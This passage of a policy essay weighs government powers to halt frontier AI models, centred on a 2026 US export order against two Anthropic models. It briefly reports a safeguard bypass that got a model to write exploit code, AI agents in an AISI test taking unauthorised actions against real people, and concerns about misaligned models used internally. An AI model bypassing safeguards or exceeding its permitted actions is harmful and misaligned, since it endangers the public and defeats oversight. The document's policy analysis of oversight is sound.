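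The pauses therefore count against a strong version of the third premise, that a developer will never stop by itself. They don't show what a developer would do if stopping were very expensive. They do suggest that a halt order could be carried out quickly, because if OpenAI can stop a training job in under a minute, it could obey an outside order about as fast. Deciding whether to give the order would take longer.

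### Liability, foreign rivals and open weights

One alternative to a power to halt is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. A company that expects harm to bring lost lawsuits or bad press has a constant reason to be careful, including about dangers no regulator has thought of. This may well be enough for moderate harms that victims can trace to a particular model. It works less well when the damage exceeds what the company is worth, or when nobody can show which model a criminal used. Reputational pressure also depends on disclosure, and five months passed between the first visa application and Anthropic's report to the State Department. British law may not provide the liability this alternative needs, since the Commons committee listed liability and redress among its ten gaps.

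Foreign competition is a harder objection to answer. A government that halts its own developers may let a country with fewer scruples take the lead, and lose both the economic benefit and any influence over how people use the technology. The White House delayed its voluntary order in May over this concern.

How much the objection matters depends on the danger. If the danger is skill at hacking, rivals' models will soon match it, and a halt only delays the danger by some months. If the danger is a fault in one model, such as a tendency to break out of its test environment, rivals' models may not share it, in which case the danger is gone for as long as the halt lasts. Grounding the 737 MAX worked this way because airlines could fly other aircraft without MCAS.

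A British power to halt or direct developers would also be limited because, as the committee notes, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. A British order could keep a faulty model out of British hospitals, but it could not stop someone abroad from using the same model to attack those hospitals. The power would be most useful to the government of the country where the developer trains its models, which for AISI's main partners is the United States.

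Once people have downloaded a model's open weights, it is too late for even the Commission to recall it. This is a reason to require approval before publication, but it doesn't justify giving up halts for models that developers still control. Under a lighter version, modeled on the FDA's rule for drug trials, developers would give 30 days' notice, during which the overseer could object. Developers of harmless models would have to wait a month, and an overseer that failed to test in time would lose its only chance to object before publication.

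## The US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the dangers of a power to halt

Congress has never passed a law for halting frontier models, and President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any licensing requirement for them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off worldwide.

### Eighteen days in June

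On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which by the company's account finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, went only to a small group of organisations that use it to secure software. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government and Britain's AISI had both helped to test these safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had also approved the release.

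Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found prompts that got Fable to give information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on 11 June, as Nolan reported in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (2026). Several calls with Dario Amodei followed, and the two sides describe them differently. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and had heard nothing until then about a threat to national security. Both accounts could be true, because 90 minutes is probably too short to repair a model's safeguards.

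At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required the company to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. "Foreign person" included people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, among them some Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

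The order was formally an approval requirement, but because people were already using the models, it was in effect a halt order. It left Anthropic to work out the fix.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

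By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also promised the government early access to important new models, computing capacity for official tests, and staff to work alongside the testers. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

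The classifier fixed the fault that led to the order, but Anthropic's promises about future models had little to do with that fault. They resemble the cooperation that Trump's executive order had described as voluntary. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and might have agreed to much of this anyway, but it made the promises while its best products were off the market.

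### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal powers. The argument behind it probably runs as follows:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses.
2. An export need not cross a border. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
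3. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation.
4. One regulation allows such letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. A section of the 2018 Act also allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
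5. Fable and Mythos are such items, and letting a foreign person use them is an export. Anthropic therefore needs a licence.

The department had often used "is informed" letters to stop sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But those letters named particular customers. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power over emerging technologies.

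The last step is the doubtful one, because someone who uses Fable sends it a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a 2016 rule in which the department explained that theoretical or potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department treated remote use of software as outside its control in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law. The bill suggests that many legislators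 thought the department lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If a laboratory can copy a model's abilities this way, access to the model starts to look like a transfer of technology. The comparison with object code counts against this reply, because someone can also extract controlled technology from object code with enough effort, yet the rule does not treat object code as released technology.

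Rozenshtein suggests another way to justify the order. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use some other controlled item, and an answer that helped someone build hacking tools might qualify. But this argument would support controlling only dangerous answers, and the letter covered both models regardless of what people asked them.

The order's geographical reach is also hard to explain. The military-intelligence regulation covers a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to Canadians and Britons too. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities are a factual basis for the fear of foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented.

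No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

### A cyber weapon or a routine task

Sacks said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities, and a trusted company had shown that those safeguards could fail. Some news outlets also reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it.

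Anthropic described a much smaller problem, saying the technique consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable found several, and for one of them it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

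These tests are good evidence of what Amazon's technique exposed, but weaker evidence of what the next technique might expose. That may have been the government's real worry, since outsiders got round part of the safeguards within two days of the release. Anthropic answered that every model has narrow bypasses and that nobody had found a universal one, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. But it also expected that someone eventually would, so the two sides disagreed partly about what future techniques would expose.

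No outside body could settle the dispute. Neither Amazon's report nor any government assessment was public. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which is part of the same department. He also said that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence decisions require.

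According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, this weakens the case for the order, but the public has only the company's word for it.

Four members of the House, two from each party, had sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the restriction lifted. In an ordinary appeal, the department would have had to answer much the same questions.

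### The dangers, and how far the episode bears them out

People who distrust a power to halt fear that officials will use it without a known standard, as they did in this case. CAISI already tests frontier models, but Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* that no published document links its findings to restrictions. Anthropic could not have looked up on 9 June what would get Fable banned on 12 June. The letter that lifted the controls also did not define what would bring them back, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

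Hoefer describes two standards the government might have been applying. Under an incremental-risk standard, it would consider how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools, while under a capability-based standard it would consider only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Suppose Fable's flaw gives attackers a 10 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and rival models would give them a 9 in 10,000 chance. The expected damage from attackers using Fable is $1 billion, but if they would switch to a rival, halting Fable prevents only $100 million of it. If the halt costs $500 million, it is worthwhile by the first figure but not the second.

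Anthropic's defence assumed the incremental standard. Hoefer thinks the capability-based standard is harder to dismiss than its critics admit, because a government cannot recall a capability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that the capability is new may mean acting too late. He also notes that the capability-based standard is much easier to administer, which could draw officials towards it whether or not it is right.

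There is some evidence of unequal treatment. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although it could find the same flaws. An official told Axios that other models were less capable than Mythos, and that any future model that matched it would have to go through the government before release. That distinction is fair if the danger lay in the underlying model, but not if it lay in the flaws that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic was not the only company affected, since two weeks after the order OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. But OpenAI received that request before launch, whereas Anthropic was threatened with prosecution after its models had been released.

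It is harder to judge whether the order was politically motivated. Anthropic was already fighting the Department of War in court, and Pete Hegseth responded to the order by writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon was right to expel the company. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme hawkishness about national security. Two facts favour the official explanation, though not conclusively: Amazon's warning was real, and a government set on punishing the company had little reason to give its models back after eighteen days. The doubt itself does some damage, as it did after Ipperwash, because the next company to get such a letter may wonder whether the motive is political.

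The order also had wider effects than its wording suggests. It named foreigners but cut off Americans too. Officials may not have minded this, since they had first asked Amodei to withdraw Fable altogether. They are less likely to have wanted to lock out Anthropic's foreign engineers. Rozenshtein observed that the company might have needed some of them to repair the fault. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories at up to 70%. The order must have barred a smaller share, because many of these people are citizens or permanent residents. Lutnick took two weeks to exempt Anthropic's foreign employees, and at first exempted them only for Mythos.

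Allied countries lost access without warning. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable. A week before the order, the president had insisted in a memorandum that no company should be able to disable AI that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the government then made Anthropic do much the same to America's allies.

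The day after the shutdown, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as the market's response to the shutdown. Z.ai must have built the model before it knew of the order, so the order can at most have helped to sell it. The United States is still worse off if foreign customers move to models that no American official can halt.

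The clearest harm was to people who defend computer systems. Finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised a letter against the order that nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). He said the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Halting Mythos 5 is especially hard to justify, because the safeguards Amazon's researchers had bypassed were Fable's, and Mythos' users were organisations Anthropic had chosen for defensive work. Part of the harm has outlasted the order. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

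Developers might also become less candid with the government if officials can use their disclosures against them. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could have this effect. So far the episode gives this fear only weak support, because the report that led to the order came from Amazon, not Anthropic, and Anthropic afterwards promised to share more. But Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the order on Amodei's own warnings about his models, and wrote that "one reaps what one sows". Another developer might decide it is safer to describe its next model modestly. This would be hard to detect, because outsiders cannot see which warnings a company withholds.

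### An improvised power or a bounded one

Some critics conclude that no government should have such a power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order a significant escalation in the "politicization of AI". On this view, officials cut off hundreds of millions of people from a popular product over a flaw that its rivals shared, then restored access eighteen days later with one more filter. If officials can do this on evidence that nobody else has checked, they will eventually do it for a bad reason.

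Defenders of the order answer that officials spent hours asking for cooperation and used the controls as a last resort. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, grant that a hostile actor could gain real advantages against fragile financial systems and infrastructure if the guardrails on such a model failed. The order also got Anthropic to stop the models within hours, whereas the NRC let Davis-Besse run for months while it looked for proof of a leak. If the harm might be irreversible, a short halt on weak evidence can be a reasonable precaution, as when a medical board suspends a surgeon.

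But a suspended surgeon soon gets a hearing, whereas Lutnick's letter allowed only an application for a licence from the same department that had sent the letter. The halt ended in a private deal before anyone independent had checked the evidence.

The government still has this power, despite the objections to it. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose maker ignored Trump's voluntary scheme, S&P Global reported. The legal doubts did little to restrain the government, because Anthropic faced penalties if it disobeyed and complied the same night. Legion LegalTech took eleven days to sue, and the controls ended a week later. Officials could do the same to another developer, and whether remote use is an export might again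 go unresolved.

The United States already has a power to halt frontier models in practice, if not clearly in law. Officials exercise it by private letter, with no published trigger or time limit. If Congress declined to legislate because it thought the power too dangerous, officials would still have this version of it. The episode is therefore better read as a reason to legislate, and people with quite different views of regulation have reached a similar conclusion. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, wants Congress to pass a framework for governing AI, as does Rozenshtein. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated Amodei's view that officials should be able to block a deployment, but asked for a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

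If Congress created a carefully limited halt order but left export controls unchanged, officials could use whichever power had fewer conditions. The Remote Access Security Act could make this worse by confirming the department's authority over remote access without saying when it may switch off a model. A court could limit the export-control power by ruling that remote use is not an export, but only if a case lasted long enough for it to rule. Thierer's worry would still apply to some extent under any statute, since officials may be more willing to use a power that is clearly lawful than one a judge might strike down.

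The administration has little reason to want such a law. Kessler said at the same hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", and a statute with conditions would let his bureau act in fewer cases than it can now.

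## Should the body that tests models also hold the power to halt them?

According to Jeffrey Kessler, CAISI analysed the danger before the Commerce Department halted Fable and Mythos in June 2026. CAISI is part of the department but could not have halted the models itself. A law on halting AI developers would have to settle whether the same body should both test models and halt them.

When one body does both jobs, the people who test a model work for the people who can order its developer to stop. The FDA and the NRC are organised this way, and so is the European Commission under the AI Act. In a divided system, the tester can only scrutinise and recommend, and a separate authority decides whether to order a halt. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology seems to have intended a divided system when it founded AISI, since it planned for the institute to pass its findings to policymakers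 and regulators. But no British regulator can halt a model because of what AISI reports.

In a divided system, information has to pass in both directions:

1. The authority tells the tester what evidence the law requires for a halt.
2. The tester reports which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards, and what the model did.
3. The tester also reports how sure it is and what it could not test.
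4. The authority gives the tester and the developer its decision, with reasons.
5. After a halt, the tester checks the developer's repair and tells the authority whether the fault has gone.

When a tester passes its findings to a separate authority, its doubts are the part most easily lost. A finding that a model gave useful help with a virus in 3 of 200 attempts, after two days of testing, could reach a minister as "the model helps people make viruses". Secrecy makes this worse. The department's founding paper explained that only governments can test for some threats to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The authority would therefore need staff whom the tester could trust with the details.

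### Investigators who cannot give orders

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and serious accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines. It determines the probable cause and recommends what regulators, manufacturers and others should change. The NTSB tells them in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, "We can only make recommendations."

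Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) inside the new Department of Transportation in 1967, then made it independent of the department in 1974. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress reasoned that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies because an accident may reveal faults in the department's own work. For example, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024, the board mainly blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its workers, but it also found that the FAA's ineffective inspections and audits had contributed, which investigators employed by the FAA would have had to write about their own agency.

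The board cannot make DOT act on its recommendations, but the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135* requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply to each one in writing within 90 days. The reply must accept the recommendation, accept part of it or refuse it, with a timetable for anything accepted and reasons for anything refused. In an internal order, DOT (2026) set a shorter limit of 30 days for urgent recommendations. The board publishes both the recommendation and the reply, so if a regulator refuses and the same kind of accident happens again, the public can read why it did not act.

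By the board's count, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. The board's web page *Safety Recommendations* gives lower numbers for that year, 67 and 9, but the ratio is similar.

These figures make the system look better than it is, because they leave out recommendations that are still open. At the end of 2025, the board considered the responses of DOT's agencies and the Coast Guard unacceptable on 197 open recommendations, 60 of them to the FAA. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* reports that over 25 years, nearly a quarter of the board's recommendations to the FAA ended either in unacceptable action or in a new recommendation after another crash. The federal railway regulator may be worse. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism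 centre's finding that the regulator had acted on just 5 of 81 recommendations.

England protects investigators in another way. The Health and Care Act 2022 created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which looks for the causes of harm to patients without assigning blame. It generally may not disclose what witnesses tell it, even to their employers or the hospital regulator, a protection known as a "safe space". A nurse can admit to giving the wrong dose without supplying evidence to whoever might discipline her. But the body may warn someone who can deal with a serious and continuing risk to safety, and the High Court can order disclosure. In July 2025 a review for the government by Penny Dash recommended moving the body into the hospital regulator as a separate branch. Nurses might then reasonably doubt that it was independent of the regulator.

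Engineers at an AI company might also speak more freely about a failed safeguard to someone who could not halt their model. That could ease the worry raised by the June order that developers will tell the government less. But test results don't need this protection, because a tester can repeat the test without relying on what anyone says. An AI law could protect what engineers say and still require the tester to send its results straight to the authority. The exception for serious and continuing risks would probably apply more often than it does in hospitals, since a halt is meant to deal with those risks.

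### Keeping overseers out of promotion and management

In 1974 Congress also split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which for twenty years had both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, scientists from the commission's laboratories had questioned whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work, and some had complained of pressure to keep quiet. The Energy Reorganization Act abolished the commission, giving its research and promotion to one new agency and its regulation to another, the NRC.

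This is a weak precedent for separating testers from enforcers, because the NRC both inspects plants and shuts them down. It is a better argument for moving AI institutes out of departments that promote AI. CAISI is in the Commerce Department, and AISI is in a department that is now also responsible for business. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would give AISI itself a promotional job, helping British AI-testing firms win customers. The government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. These firms sell testing, not frontier models, so the conflict would be milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's. But AISI would have some reason to stay on good terms with the developers who hire these firms.

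Other laws stop overseers from managing what they oversee. Seventy American federal bodies each have an inspector general, who audits and investigates the body from inside, makes recommendations, and reports to its head and to Congress. The idea goes back to the late 1950s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). After finding mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, a House committee recommended in 1976 that all the department's auditors and investigators be put under one official with "no program operating responsibilities". Two years later a Senate committee explained that people cannot audit a programme properly if they work for whoever runs it.

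Congress enacted a narrower bar than the committee's phrase suggests. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 422* lets the head of an agency transfer related functions to its inspector general, but not "program operating responsibilities". The section does not stop Congress from giving an inspector general other work.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, has a broader restriction. Section 20 of the *Charities Act 2011* gives it no authority to act as a trustee or to be "directly involved in the administration of a charity". The section allows two exceptions, both powers to direct. Under section 84, the commission can order trustees or staff to take a specified action it considers to be in the charity's interests. It must first open a formal inquiry and be satisfied that there has been misconduct or mismanagement, or that the charity's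 property needs protection. It cannot order anything that conflicts with the charity's purposes. Under section 85, it can direct how someone uses the charity's property.

The Act treats whatever trustees do under a section 84 order as a proper use of their powers, which gives them some protection if the action turns out badly. Under the responsibility test, one would expect this of a direction. The commission also has a *Power to direct specified action not to be taken*, which is closer to a halt order and, like the section 84 power, depends on an open inquiry.

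| Body | Jobs that the law keeps apart | Who can give orders after an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Investigating accidents and regulating transport | The transport regulators |
| Health Services Safety Investigations Body | Finding causes and assigning blame | Health regulators and employers |
| NRC | Regulating nuclear power and promoting it | The NRC |
| Inspectors general | Auditing a programme and running it | The head of the agency |
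| Charity Commission | Overseeing a charity and running it | The Charity Commission |

The NRC and the Charity Commission can both act on their own findings, although the law bars them from running the organisations they oversee. That restriction is therefore a good reason not to let an AI institute direct developers, but little reason to deny it the power to halt them.

### The case for a single body

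Few people can test frontier models well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff AISI's "most critical asset" and note that it pays less than private companies do. In May 2024, AISI's technical team had just over 30 people. A separate authority with the power to halt models would need some people with the same skills to tell a serious finding from a weak one. It might hire them away from AISI, which would weaken the testing. Or it might do without them and accept whatever AISI told it, in which case AISI would in effect be making the decision.

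A second decision also takes time. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB soon found that a helicopter route ran too close to the path of aircraft using one of the runways. It issued urgent recommendations on 7 March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. But the NTSB says that closing a recommendation usually takes several years. In January 2026 it issued 50 more recommendations about the collision. Six months later its chair complained that serious gaps remained (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

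For AI, even the 30 days that DOT allows for an urgent reply could be too long. If a flaw has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each week, as in the earlier example, waiting 30 days for the authority's decision would raise the chance that the disaster happens first from 0.3% to about 4%, and waiting 90 days would raise it to about 12%. A law could give the authority two days instead, but someone there would have to be ready to judge a technical report over a weekend.

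Testers who cannot act are also easier to ignore. The railway regulator had good investigations and still did not act on most of their recommendations. A developer that knows the institute has no power over it may put its effort into persuading the authority, whose officials will probably know less about the model.

A body that both tests models and can halt them can become attached to its own conclusions. If AISI passed a model in March and found a danger in it in May, halting the model would mean admitting that the first test had missed something. Once it had ordered a halt, it would have a reason to test the repair harshly, because a quick release might suggest that the halt had been unnecessary. A separate authority has less at stake in the test. British workplace inspectors both inspect and order work to stop, but an employment tribunal can overturn their orders, so a good appeal system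 may make separation less important.

### Applying this to AI institutes

AISI has access to models only when developers consent, and the dispute in September showed how easily it can lose that access. Developers might become even less willing to share a model with an institute that could halt it. Giving the power to halt to a separate authority would not help much, because a developer that expects the institute to report a bad result to that authority has nearly the same reason to withhold the model. The developer would have less reason to worry only if the authority often ignored the institute, and then the testing would protect nobody. Under either arrangement, the tester needs a legal right of access.

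AISI also works voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI to make their models more secure. If it helped a company design a filter and then had to decide whether the filter was good enough to end a halt, it would partly be judging its own work. To avoid much the same conflict, Congress kept inspectors general from running programmes.

Many of the best testers come from the companies whose models they test. By February 2024 AISI had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind. An official who used to work for a developer, or hopes to work for one next, may go easy on it or be hard on its rivals. This matters more when the official's decision can cost a company billions. A small authority could refuse to employ anyone who had recently worked for a developer, but an institute with that rule would lose many of its best candidates. The authority would still rely on the institute's staff for the facts.

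The institute also runs powerful models itself, sometimes with safety filters switched off to see what they can do. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its tests took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. This went on for about three days before the security team noticed. Staff then stopped the test within roughly an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered that risk quickly enough as models improved. It said it intended to have METR carry out an outside review, and the two were still working out the scope.

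AI companies had similar accidents in the same year. If AISI had held the power to halt, it might have had to stop a company from running the kind of test it was running itself. METR can criticise AISI but cannot order it to stop, and the ministers who could give that order also promote its work. Probably the best reason for having a separate authority is that it could halt AISI's tests as well as a developer's.

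Such an authority would need a few technical experts of its own and a duty to answer the institute within days. The institute could have the power to stop a model only until the authority decides, as an inspector can close a staircase before a tribunal reviews it. The authority's reply would also have to stay confidential for longer than DOT's replies to the NTSB do, because a published account of how to get around a model's safeguards would tell people how to do it, while a report that an aircraft's bolts were missing doesn't enable anyone to bring one down.

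## How a power to halt could be limited

Whether one body or two hold the power to halt AI developers, the law has to specify the grounds for an order, how long it lasts and who can overturn it. The Commerce Department had no published rule on any of these when it acted against Fable and Mythos in June 2026. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) takes its title from this lack of rules.

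Four American proposals from 2026 answer these questions differently. OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, and Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations for his state on 18 November, which are summarized in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). None of the four had become law by early December.

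| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer, after CAISI has tested the model | A government agency, or a court at the agency's request | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The state |
| Trigger | None, because nobody can order a halt | One of four listed violations | A "covered incident" that has already occurred | An emergency, which the summary does not define |
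| Scope | Public release of the most capable models | Models of the largest developers, "as deployed" | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million from them | Dangerous models; also AI that designs its own successors |
| Duration | Not applicable; testing has a deadline | Until the developer corrects the violation; emergency orders could lapse without a court's support | No limit | Not in the summary |
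| Review | Not applicable; the developer publishes the findings and its response | Fast-track review by a court | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then a federal appeal court | Not in the summary |
| Penalty | Unspecified, for breaking testing and reporting duties | Fines that rise with worldwide revenue | Up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order | Not in the summary |

### OpenAI: a compulsory test and no veto

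Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to test the most capable models before public release. It would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and then recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded.

This would let CAISI scrutinize developers more than it can now, since they can currently decline to take part. But if its testers found that a model gave novices real help in making a virus, the developer could publish that finding and release the model on the same day. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier models that nobody has evaluated. That would put pressure on developers to submit their models for testing, but the ban would not cover models that were tested and did badly.

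The law would set a deadline for each test. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline resembles the FDA's 30-day window for reviewing proposed drug trials, but CAISI could not impose a hold. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's test would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with them.

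OpenAI has a reasonable argument for starting this way. CAISI is small, and a body that can block releases before it knows how to judge them will either hold up harmless models or approve dangerous ones. The blueprint would add to CAISI's responsibilities in stages, as the center gained staff and money.

The order of those stages matters because OpenAI also wants federal law to displace state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could override the state laws years before CAISI has working tests to replace them. Several of the blueprint's duties also depend on the term "severe risk", which it never defines, and definitions can take a long time. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, but four years later it was still not settled which incidents they had to report.

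The blueprint remains a company's proposal. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* repeated that the federal government, through CAISI, should lead the testing of the most advanced systems.

### Anthropic: remedies for listed violations

Anthropic thinks the government should be able to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, but it offers a menu of ways to do so instead of a single design. In the main version, an agency could act only after one of these violations:

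1. The developer has not completed and published the safety documents or independent evaluation that the law requires.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or not sufficiently disinterested.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with their safeguards.

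The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

One optional safeguard, "cabined discretion", would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. This would make it hard for an official to halt a company out of political hostility, because someone outside the agency would first have to find a danger or a defect in the paperwork. It would also stop the agency from acting on a danger that its own testers had found and the evaluator had missed.

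The evaluator therefore matters a great deal, and the developer would normally hire it. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might look for the least demanding one. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. It also hopes that a government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself. If that agency also sought the remedies, though, the ban on using its own assessment would constrain it very little.

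Another option is to require the agency to sue for any remedy. Because a lawsuit may be too slow, Anthropic suggests that an agency facing an imminent catastrophe could impose a provisional remedy, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Similarly, the British Treasury's orders to the Bank of England lapse unless Parliament approves them.

The framework leaves it unclear whether an agency could halt a model that only the developer's own staff use. The fourth violation covers models "as deployed", and elsewhere the framework uses "deploys" for internal use too. It also requires risk reports to cover any internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale. A developer could still argue that the remedies concern customers, because they use the words "usage" and "access". None of the remedies mentions stopping a training run.

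This gap is significant by the company's own account of the danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. In mid-July, the company's most capable model overall was unreleased.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents the framework as a proposal to governments, and no legislature has adopted it. In October a draft bill by the company leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) described the bill as a variation on the Frontier Act, another proposal, and said the bill was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. In June Anthropic had written that Congress should displace state law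 only with a federal regime at least as strong as the company's framework.

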